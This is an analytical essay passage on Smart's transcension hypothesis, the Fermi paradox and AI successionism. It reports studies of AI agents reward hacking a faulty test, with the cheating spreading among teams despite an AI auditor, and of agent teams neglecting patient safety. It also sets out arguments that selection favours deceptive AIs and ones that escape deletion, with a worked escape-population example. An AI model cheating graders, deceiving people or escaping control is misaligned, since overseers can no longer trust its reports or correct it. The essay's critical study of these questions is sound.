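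### Searches for waste heat

Expanding civilizations should be visible even if they never send a message. Any large use of energy produces waste heat, and Loeb told Universe Today that even the most advanced civilization can't avoid this. If a civilization surrounded its stars with solar collectors, the collectors would absorb the stars' visible light and give off infrared radiation instead.

In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues published a search of about 100,000 galaxies using the WISE infrared satellite. They found none in which a civilization was turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into waste heat. About fifty galaxies were unusually bright in infrared, but warm dust can have the same effect. Project Hephaistos searched about five million individual stars and announced seven candidates in 2024. Other astronomers soon found that three of them appear close to radio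 sources in the sky. These sources are probably distant dusty galaxies that account for the extra infrared.

The search of 100,000 galaxies makes Smart's problem worse. If each galaxy had produced 2 million civilizations, there would have been 200 billion in all, and none had taken over its galaxy's starlight. The chance of a civilization doing this would then have to be less than about one in 200 billion, assuming most had enough time to spread. A much simpler explanation is that there were never so many civilizations.

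Searches for waste heat are a weak test of withdrawal, because a civilization could in principle dump its heat into a large black hole. Finding no waste heat is evidence against the idea that expanding civilizations with high energy use are common, but it doesn't show whether other civilizations are hidden or don't exist.

### Hidden or modest civilizations

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, in which advanced civilizations know about us and deliberately leave us alone, like animals in a nature reserve. Smart's ethical rule would give them a motive. The zoo hypothesis also requires every civilization to cooperate, but its members could enforce this if they are still nearby and in contact, whereas Smart's civilizations could not because they soon leave.

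*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) counts both the zoo hypothesis and transcension among "rather extreme explanations" and prefers a mundane one, in which the galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations, none with technology far beyond ours. Like the other two, this explanation must apply to every civilization, but a physical limit could hold them all back without any agreement among them. However, known physics seems to leave a great deal of room for improvement, at least in computing.

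Some recent authors have generalized the transcension hypothesis. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) argues that we can't detect advanced intelligences because they have gone through "unconstrained transcension". Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, suggests that technology makes up for weaknesses such as poor memory and short lives, and that minds without these weaknesses would abandon it. The most advanced minds would then leave no technological traces, and Vinn takes the lack of observed traces as possible evidence of maturity.

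If the minds leave no trace, though, the sky looks the same whether they exist or not. Smart's version is easier to test because finding an old civilization that still leaks radio waves would count against it.

### Expanding civilizations that have not reached us

Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson explain the silence with civilizations that expand rather than withdraw. They call these civilizations "grabby", meaning that they spread quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, a review of their paper, Moore (2022) considers the model a significant advance.

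The model starts from the puzzle of why we appeared so early. Small stars will shine for trillions of years, so if life can develop around them, most civilizations ought to appear much later than we did. Hanson and his colleagues suggest that grabby civilizations will have filled the universe by then, so newcomers like us can only appear early. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

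We don't see expanding civilizations because they follow close behind their own light. If one started a billion light-years away and spread at 90 percent of the speed of light, its first light would reach us after a billion years and the civilization itself after about 1.11 billion, so we could see it coming only for the last 110 million years. In 2002, Finney imagined that such an expansion might look like huge spherical regions where the galaxies are dark in visible light and glow in the far infrared.

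The model is hard to reconcile with a belief in many quiet civilizations. Hanson and his colleagues calculate that we can expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if no more than about one in 10,000 turns grabby. To expect 2 million, the chance would have to be about one in 20 billion.

But the estimates depend on two disputed assumptions. One is that intelligence requires several hard steps, which Mills and colleagues have challenged. The other is that planets of small, long-lived stars are suitable for advanced life. If those planets aren't suitable, humans didn't arrive especially early, and there is no puzzle to explain.

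### How surprising the silence is

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the silence needs no special explanation. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction with planets, and ne is the number of suitable planets for each of those stars. The next three factors are the fractions of planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and L is how long a civilization remains detectable. People tend to use one best guess for each factor, which hides how uncertain some of them are.

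Sandberg and his coauthors illustrate this with nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the average value of 0.1 for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or a hundred in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. But if all nine factors are drawn at random many times, the galaxy is empty in about 21 percent of the draws, even though an average of a hundred makes that sound practically impossible. A few draws with thousands of civilizations raise the average.

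They then did the same with realistic ranges for the factors in the Drake equation. The origin of life is especially uncertain, with a range that spans many powers of ten. After taking the silence into account, they put the chance that we are alone at 53 to 99.6 percent for the galaxy and 39 to 85 percent for the observable universe. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) asked why nobody had thought of this before and concluded that exotic explanations were unnecessary.

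The percentages depend heavily on how the three authors turned ignorance about the origin of life into probabilities, and a biologist who thinks life starts easily would get lower ones. But their main point, that nobody knows enough about the origin of life to rule out that it is extremely rare, is hard to dispute.

This limits how much the silence can support Smart's hypothesis. Suppose a silent sky is certain if transcension occurs and has a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. The silence then doubles the odds of transcension, so someone who had put them at 1 to 100 should now put them at 1 to 50. The silence would be much stronger evidence if biologists discovered that life and intelligence arise easily, because an empty galaxy would then be an implausible explanation for it.

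## Whether a cosmic trend gives grounds to expect safe AI

Smart believes the universe protects growing complexity from catastrophe, much as an immune system protects a body. This idea, which he calls developmental immunity, is a large part of why he expects the arrival of advanced AI to go well. In an essay on human resilience, Smart (2026) calls the transition "a source of comfort, not fear".

His argument runs through *The transcension hypothesis* and his later essays, and it has four premises:

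1. Complexity on Earth has survived every catastrophe so far and has kept growing.
2. Developing systems become more stable as they mature.
3. Ethics and empathy grow with the complexity of a network.
4. Advanced AI will be the most complex network yet.

He concludes that advanced AI will be more ethical than people, and that the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, should therefore be low.

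Smart conceded in 2021 that there was little science to prove or disprove such beliefs. He thought then that general AI was many decades away, but by early 2026 he was writing that AI had begun to improve itself. His reassurance stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the timing, though there is now much less time to check its premises.

Smart expects machines to learn millions of times as fast as people, and says that their ethics and goals will then drive the future. The premise about ethics matters most, because if he is right about their speed and wrong about their ethics, people will have little power to correct the machines.

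### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, through at least five mass extinctions. But anyone who studies the history of their own planet will find that life survived, because otherwise they wouldn't exist. Even if catastrophes had sterilized 999 of every 1,000 planets like ours, the inhabitants of the remaining one would find an unbroken record of life.

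Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in *Risk Analysis* in 2010. Let P be the chance that a certain catastrophe strikes a planet, and Q the chance that observers still appear if it does. Among planets with observers, the share that had the catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the share is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 percent. The catastrophe strikes half of all planets, but observers who judge by histories like their own will think it much rarer. As Q approaches zero, the share does too, so the deadliest events are the most underrepresented in the record.

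The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record isn't biased in this way. Our survival would be more likely if catastrophes were rare, so perhaps it is evidence that they are. But we could learn little about AI from even an unbiased record of asteroids and volcanoes, because it contains no case of a species building machines more capable than itself.

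Near misses are better evidence, because people survive to record them. In 1962 Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, reportedly refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Each outcome seems to have depended heavily on one person's judgment, whereas we would expect several independent barriers to stop such crises if something were protecting civilization.

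### Survival of complexity and survival of humans

A nuclear war would probably not have ended life on Earth, so Smart might not count it as a failure of developmental immunity. He holds that networks always progress, though individuals and groups may not. He calls mass extinctions "catalytic" because they eliminated most species but little genetic diversity, and new forms then spread quickly.

By common estimates, though, life took five to ten million years to recover from the worst extinction, about 252 million years ago.

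Smart thinks that one group of dinosaurs, which included *Troodon*, was evolving toward a humanlike, tool-using form when the asteroid hit. So by his account, the leading candidates for intelligence on Earth died out, and the network did well without them.

Smart treats the fall of Rome the same way. A commenter named Alex objected that Western civilization took more than a thousand years to recover. Smart replied that monks went on spreading useful techniques, water wheels multiplied, and the center of science moved to the Middle East, so the network as a whole kept accelerating. He may be right, but that didn't protect many people in Britain, whose lives, as Alex pointed out, got worse after the Romans left.

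Smart's list of catastrophes that complexity has survived can't show that human extinction is unlikely. If AI killed every human being and went on doing science, complexity would have survived again, so the extinction would count as another success.

In 2026 Smart reassures readers more directly that older networks don't disappear when new ones emerge but form a closer partnership with them. This is true of broad kinds of organization, such as single cells, which still thrive hundreds of millions of years after the first animals appeared. It is much less true of particular species. More than 99 percent of all species that have ever lived are extinct, including Neanderthals, who did not survive the arrival of modern humans.

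### Miscarriage, puberty and stability

Smart's example of growing stability is pregnancy. Roughly 10 to 15 percent of recognized pregnancies end in miscarriage, mostly in the first twelve weeks. After twenty weeks, the risk of losing the baby before birth is well under 1 percent in rich countries.

Alex suggested this was survivorship bias, since embryos with serious defects die early, leaving the healthy ones. Smart answered that he was describing a survival curve, which gives the odds of surviving from each point onward. He agreed that early embryos tolerate fewer errors, but guessed that the better regulation of a mature body matters more.

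Both effects are probably real, but the early deaths of defective embryos could produce a falling curve by themselves. Suppose that 20 embryos in 100 have a defect that gives them a 50 percent chance of dying each month, while the other 80 have a constant risk of 1 percent. About 11 percent of the group dies in the first month and less than 2 percent of those remaining die in the fifth, although no embryo has become any safer. We can observe only one technological civilization, and we don't know whether it is like the embryos with the defect or like the others.

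Smart also told Alex that the odds of survival improve steadily until maturity, but they are best at around age ten. In the United States in 2019, about 13 of every 100,000 children aged 5 to 14 died, compared with about 70 per 100,000 people aged 15 to 24. Smart compares the arrival of AI to puberty. The risk of death rises during and after puberty, partly because teenagers gain access to cars, drugs and weapons before their judgment has matured. The analogy with growing up therefore gives at least as much reason for worry as for comfort.

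### The silent sky and the Great Filter

Other civilizations could show us whether the transition to AI is usually safe, but we haven't found any. Smart's explanation is that they withdraw, which would mean that they came through it. Another is that they die out early. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change probabilities, shows why the silence can't favor either explanation over the other:

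P(T | S) / P(X | S) = [P(T) / P(X)] × [P(S | T) / P(S | X)]

The hypothesis that civilizations transcend and the hypothesis that they die out early predict a silent sky equally well, so the silence doesn't change the odds between them.

The table adds two other explanations. The starting probabilities are only illustrative. The last column assumes that astronomers also find that life is common, and that this discovery is one tenth as likely if civilizations almost never arise as it is otherwise.

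| Civilizations usually... | Starting probability | Chance of silence | Given silence | If life is also common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcend | 10% | 100% | 17% | 30% |
| Die out early | 20% | 100% | 33% | 60% |
| Never arise | 30% | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| Expand visibly | 40% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The silence raises the probability of transcension from 10 to 17 percent, but it raises the probability of early extinction by the same factor.

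At least one step between lifeless matter and a civilization that spreads visibly through space must be one that almost nothing gets past. Robin Hanson named this step the Great Filter in the 1990s. We are already past it if it is the origin of life, but it is still ahead of us if it comes after the invention of advanced technology. Transcension would also be a filter ahead of us, though a harmless one if Smart is right.

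Smart expects life to be common on planets like ours and would take its discovery as support for the transcension hypothesis. But in the table, the same discovery raises the probability of early extinction to 60 percent, because it makes an early filter less likely. To count the discovery as support, Smart would need a separate reason to think that transcension is more likely than extinction.

The lack of detected alien civilizations is also poor evidence that AI is deadly. Michael Garrett suggested in *Acta Astronautica* in 2024 that AI might be the Great Filter. But machines that had destroyed their makers could still spread through the galaxy, so AI would explain the lack of detections only if the machines usually stopped working too or did not spread.

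### Ethics and complexity

Smart's separate reason for expecting safe AI is that ethics grows with complexity. His evidence comes mainly from human history, and he cites Steven Pinker and others who argue that people have become less violent. Murder rates in Western Europe fell from perhaps 20 or 30 a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about 1 today. Historians usually credit stronger states, courts and changing manners. Smart thinks the growing complexity of human networks causes such changes, but he measures neither complexity nor ethics, so nobody can check whether they rise together.

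How people treat animals may be a better comparison than how they treat one another, because a machine far more capable than we are would stand in roughly the same relation to us as we do to other animals. One of Smart's commenters brought up pigs. As society has grown more complex, concern for animals has grown, and in 2022 Britain legally recognized octopuses and lobsters as sentient. But people also kill far more animals than they did in 1961. The world now produces about five times as much meat as it did then, much of it on factory farms.

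The 2026 essay makes claims about AI that are easier to test. Smart writes that ethics is already emerging in groups of AIs and that we increasingly rely on AIs to audit other AIs. He also expects people to have personal AIs that will act on their behalf and keep large corporate and government systems in check. Several research groups have compared AI models working alone with the same models working together.

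### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, models that can use tools and act with little supervision. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its program expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed that test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

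Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed the automatic check, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

An AI auditor approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there (34 percent) cheated anyway. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting the rejected cheats would stop the spread.

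Other measures had very different effects:

| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent's note in the shared record | 96% | 93% |
| Line saying an audit had reversed the approval | 96% | 68% |
| One warning in the team chat | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the team chat | 76% | 2.5% |
| Warnings in networks of 256 agents | 30% | 12% |

The last three rows come from experiments in which the record didn't mark the cheat as approved. Once the record marked it as approved, 82 percent of agents cheated even after a warning in the chat. Honest agents can therefore do a lot of good, provided they speak up before the system has accepted the cheat.

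In the networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and Vaid planted one agent that cheated persistently in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Team size alone made almost no difference. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did.

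Smart is right in one respect, because the groups developed something like social norms. But those norms depended on what the agents had seen the system accept, and a faulty test was enough to produce a bad norm. Larger groups weren't more ethical, though the rate of unethical behavior was already close to zero and left little room for improvement.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an approved cheat. This gives some support to Smart's idea that people are domesticating their machines, and it suggests that how developers train a model matters a great deal. But Vaid notes that another group found an earlier Claude model much more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

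The experiments also bear on Smart's advice to consult at least two competing AIs before any critical decision and to pause if they disagree. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1 percent of the time. But if one has seen the other's work, they may agree only because it copied. Smart's advice is good as long as people ask the AIs separately.

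All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that cheating can spread quickly, but they don't measure how often it does in ordinary use.

### Teams without anyone in charge of safety

Groups of AIs can also behave worse when no agent cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

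The two goals conflict. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 costs $500 each, which brings the average to $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between missing cases and spending too much, and the teams usually missed more cases than single agents did.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Greater capability therefore didn't reliably make teams safer or less safe.

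Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who leave it to others to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Controlling statistically for these three behaviors shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

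The researchers tried several remedies. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped in some cases. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and close to that level on the news task for all but one model.

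Smart could welcome this result, since he thinks a healthy system needs a little control from the top. But the researchers added the safety lead. The teams didn't develop one on their own, even though their models behaved better alone. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams of other models may behave differently.

*Worse Together* (2026) is relevant to Smart's hopes for personal AIs. Across four simulated settings, people often fared worse with separate agents than with a single shared coordinator. Some agents stopped taking part or left work unfinished, and some users' requests never reached the agent that needed them. The size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depended on the model and the setting. A team lead or extra guidance could restore performance, but the paper warns that shared workspaces may have neither.

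Smart might reply that these networks are young and that people will retire the AIs that behave badly. That is possible, because a few rounds of an experiment are very short compared with the years of selection he has in mind. But this argument depends on what people select for rather than on the complexity of the network, and selection can also be a reason for concern.

### Selection for escape

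The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks uses evolution to argue the opposite in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, some are copied more than others, and their successors inherit their features. Companies and governments compete to use the most effective agents and hand over more and more decisions to them. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be deceptive and to seek power, because selection usually favors selfishness.

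Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs, which breeders have often selected for meekness and obedience. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, because blind selection tends to favor selfishness, whereas breeders get the traits they select for. People currently decide which AI systems to build, copy and discard, so AI is domesticated in this sense.

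Boudry and Friederich add that competition can make a technology safer. In commercial aviation, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Airlines had strong reasons to avoid crashes, and regulators insisted on safety. They accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are hard to understand. They also stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AIs to kill.

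Selection alone doesn't imply selfishness. But breeders can select only for what they can observe, and they may get other traits with it. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. In Vaid's experiments, the automatic check rewarded programs that passed the visible tests, which is slightly different from rewarding correct programs, and many agents exploited the difference without needing an instinct for self-preservation.

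Deception is a harder case, because an AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that a Darwinian version would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers stopping it. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because a model could acquire a reason to deceive during training, without any long evolutionary history.

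In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue that imperfect control over the reproduction of AI systems will select most strongly for traits that help them escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes the paper in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

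Suppose a security program deletes 99 percent of the unauthorized copies of an AI every day, and each remaining copy becomes ten. The population then shrinks to a tenth of its size each day, so a million copies become one in six days. Now suppose there is also a single copy of a variant that escapes deletion half the time. The variant's population grows fivefold each day and exceeds 15,000 after six days.

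Müller and his colleagues also think dogs are a misleading comparison. Breeders selected animals for traits that made them easy to control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which may help it to deceive people and escape. They point out that escape doesn't require great intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

The calculation applies only if AI systems copy themselves without permission and pass on their variations, which is different from a company training a new model and putting it on the market. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that had "gone feral" in this way would be dangerous, so the main disagreement is about how likely AIs are to go feral.

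Müller and his colleagues want complete, centralized human control over the reproduction of AI. Smart prefers an ecosystem that is mostly outside anyone's control, and he cites a projection that AI on local devices will overtake the large centralized systems by 2031. Complete control would probably be impossible in that world, because anyone with a model on their own computer can copy and alter it. Smart relies on other AIs to catch the dangerous ones, but this kind of auditing worked only partly in Vaid's experiments.

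### Evidence that could support either side

Researchers could test Smart's claim that ethics comes from complexity by putting copies of a single model into increasingly large and connected groups, without adding safety measures. They would have to define complexity and misconduct beforehand and let the groups run for hundreds of rounds. If misconduct fell steadily as complexity grew, and kept falling on new kinds of tasks, that would be the first direct evidence for the claim. If it fell only when someone appointed a safety lead or improved the tests, the cause would be design rather than complexity.

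Smart would also have to say what happens to humans. A useful version of developmental immunity would predict, for example, that the number of serious accidents per year falls as AI becomes more capable and widespread. Human deaths and loss of control would count as failures, whatever happens to the network.

Those who expect selection to favor programs that escape could test their claim on an isolated computer, using programs that copy themselves with slight variations. The designers would delete every program they caught trying to escape, while also selecting for ability. The results would support Müller and his colleagues if escape attempts became more successful over many generations, and Boudry and Friederich if the designers kept such attempts rare while the programs became much more capable. Outside the laboratory, it would be most useful to know how many AI systems are running without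 anyone's permission, how long they last, and whether their copies differ in ways that help them spread.

Neither kind of experiment tests the case that worries people most, in which the system is far more capable than whoever is checking it. In Vaid's study, the AI reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it was checking. Nobody can yet safely run an experiment with a much more capable system.

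## Whether the next step is inevitable or good

Some people who build or promote AI think cosmic history shows that we should accept or welcome succession, in which AI replaces humans as the beings that shape the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists", who see AI as "the next step in cosmic evolution". In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres objects that the label overlooks people who reject AI as a successor but want altered versions of themselves, such as minds uploaded to computers, to take over from our species.

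Two arguments for succession are easy to confuse. The argument from inevitability is that the trend will continue whatever we do, so resistance is pointless. The argument from value is that the universe tends toward AI, so AI is good. A person can accept one without the other. For example, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a big AI lab who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. This person says "we cannot stop" superintelligence now, but that he would prefer a different outcome.

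### Sutton's age of design

The computer scientist Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. His slides for *Creating Human-level AI*, a talk from the mid-2010s, divide the history of life into an Age of Replicators, when the most prominent things copy themselves, and an Age of Design, when the most prominent things are designed. He gave human-level AI about a 90 percent chance of eventually arriving, allowing for the possibility that people might destroy themselves first.

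By September 2025 he was more certain. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable because no single authority runs the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to think positively about it. He said that designed intelligence is, from "the point of view of the universe", the fourth great stage, after stars, planets and life, and that we should be proud to bring it about.

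Sutton says that parents can make intelligent children without understanding intelligence, whereas the makers of a designed intelligence understand it and can change it. This doesn't describe today's AI very well, because developers only partly understand the models they make. They work roughly as Sutton recommends in his own slides, designing only general principles and leaving the rest to data and computation.

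Sutton also opposes strict control of powerful AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating such systems as slaves would be unethical, and that it may sometimes be better to regard AI systems as citizens than as tools, though he makes exceptions for systems such as self-driving cars. Sutton (2026) wrote in the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA, that one can view AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", in which case people should embrace it.

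### Effective accelerationism and England's physics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. Two of its founders, writing as Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), explained its basis in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They think this tendency produced life and intelligence, and they consider capitalism a form of intelligence. They want to follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations, and have "no particular allegiance" to biological life.

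They credit the physicist Jeremy England, who uses the term "dissipative adaptation" for the way matter can change shape as it absorbs energy and gives it off as heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* traces the e/acc claim to "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", which England and two colleagues published in 2016. His work builds on an earlier result about systems in surroundings at a steady temperature T:

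chance of a change / chance of its exact reversal = e^(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the change releases and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a change releases ten times kT, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. This ratio grows exponentially with the heat released, but it compares a change only with its own reversal, whereas the e/acc claim compares different futures. Burning wood releases a lot of heat, and ash practically never turns back into wood. But the formula doesn't determine how soon a fire will start, and a wooden house can stand for centuries.

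In 2013 England applied this result to things that copy themselves. If something makes copies at a rate g and its copies fall apart at a rate δ, then for each copy

Q / kT + ΔS / k ≥ ln(g / δ)

where ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy. Take a molecule that copies itself in about an hour and lasts about four years, roughly England's figures for RNA. The ratio g/δ is 35,000, so the left side must be at least 10.5. The reaction that joins RNA's units can supply about 17. DNA lasts tens of millions of years and would need about 26, so it couldn't copy itself that fast using the same reaction. This is a useful result about the origin of life, but it only sets a minimum. Durable things that copy themselves quickly have to release heat, but releasing more heat doesn't make anything copy itself.

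The 2016 paper does compare different outcomes. It shows that an arrangement's likelihood depends partly on how much energy the system absorbed and dissipated on the way there, but also on the energy of the arrangement itself and how easily the system can reach it. In 2021 England and other colleagues reported in *Science* that small robots with flapping arms, placed inside a ring, tended to settle into orderly patterns in which their movements jostled them least. These needn't be the patterns that use the most energy.

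England has shown that a supply of energy can help select some arrangements of matter over others, but not that the universe favors whatever uses the most energy. His experiments and calculations concern molecules, particles and simple machines rather than economies or AI.

### Worthy successors and partners

Daniel Faggella, founder of the research firm Emerj, is more selective about what should replace us. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a "worthy successor" as something with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value than all of humanity". The word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from the other qualities.

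Faggella interviewed Smart about this idea in January 2026. In *Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence*, Faggella says Smart describes artificial general intelligence as a "meta-system transition" as large as the emergence of cells or brains. In his series, Faggella asks which intelligences "deserve" to steer the future, so he allows for successors that don't deserve to. The size of a transition doesn't show whether the resulting successor deserves to steer the future.

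In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humans.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, also considers AI a great transition but doesn't think it requires replacement. In his chapter for Antikythera, he uses the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's idea of a major evolutionary transition, in which units that used to reproduce separately join into a larger one that reproduces as a whole. The units divide the work, and the larger one gains new ways of storing and passing on information. Complex cells arose from simpler ones this way.

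Agüera y Arcas sees AI as a similar partnership between people and machines. He points out that bacteria still live alongside complex cells, and asexual species alongside sexual ones. AI systems depend on people, agriculture and human culture, so he sees no natural contest over who is in charge. He thinks there will probably still be humans in ten thousand years, "if we don't mess up". He also writes that "monoculture is not scaling; it's collapse", and warns against filling the universe with one kind of thing.

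This is the least threatening of these accounts, but a partnership can be bad for one of the partners. Agüera y Arcas himself cites evidence that farming damaged people's health and freedom for thousands of years, and notes that nobody considers battery chickens winners just because there are so many of them. Partners may also lose their independence. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, but human mitochondria now have only 37 genes of their own and can't survive outside a cell. Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory, was among the biologists who warned in 2026 that AI may evolve to escape human control.

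### Inevitability and delay

Sutton's four reasons for inevitability are claims about politics, research and power, and they don't depend on the cosmic stages of dust, stars and planets. He brings in those stages only when he discusses how we should feel.

The reasons are plausible but not certain. Governments have sometimes restrained a technology without a world authority. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nobody has credibly reported cloning a human baby, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. AI is much harder to restrain because it is so valuable and so many people can work on it, as Sutton points out in his slides. His conclusion is also very broad, since "AI or augmented humans" covers a world without people as well as one where people use AI to become more capable.

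Even if some form of succession is inevitable, cosmic history doesn't tell us when it will happen. Compared with the age of the universe, a delay of ten years is

10 / 13.8 billion ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

or less than a billionth. On Sagan's Cosmic Calendar it would last about a fiftieth of a second. Christian's thresholds, Chaisson's graph and Smart's stages would look the same if superintelligence arrived in 2030, 2040 or 2100. The fitted curves do give dates, but those depend almost entirely on the last few events in each list. Sutton's table of milestones has only a question mark beside AI.

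Trends in AI itself can be poor guides to timing too. Sutton's slides include a graph of Go programs' improving strength, which suggested that a computer would be world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017. Since a trend in a single game was off by eight years, we can't use one that runs from galaxies to societies to predict what will happen this decade.

Something can also be practically certain in the long run and still be easy to delay. Suppose that in any year before superintelligence exists, there is a fixed chance that someone will build it. Lowering this chance makes a large difference to people alive now, though it makes almost none over five centuries:

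| Chance each year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99.3% |

Members of the US Congress and heads of AI companies have made proposals in the 2026 political debate over whether to slow AI down. The debate is about timing on a scale of years and decades, who should build advanced AI, and what safeguards it needs. Cosmic history doesn't help answer these questions. It also doesn't determine what an AI system will value, which may matter more than when the system arrives.

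A person who takes the cosmic view seriously may have a reason to wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that someone who wants to maximize good over the whole future should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, so a ten-year delay loses very little by comparison. This supports slowing down only if the delay reduces the risk, which is disputed. Delay also has a downside for people living now, some of whom may die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

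The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* argues that as long as people can refuse or set limits, they should examine both the supposed benefits of a future without humans and whether it is possible. Sutton seems to accept that people have some choice, since he told Patel that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed, which requires that people can refuse it or at least influence its form. Effective accelerationists also treat the pace of change as a choice when they urge people to speed it up.

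### Hume, Spencer and Huxley

The argument that AI is good because the universe tends toward it needs a further premise, that whatever the universe tends toward is good. David Hume noticed in 1740 that writers on morality often moved from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how one followed from the other.

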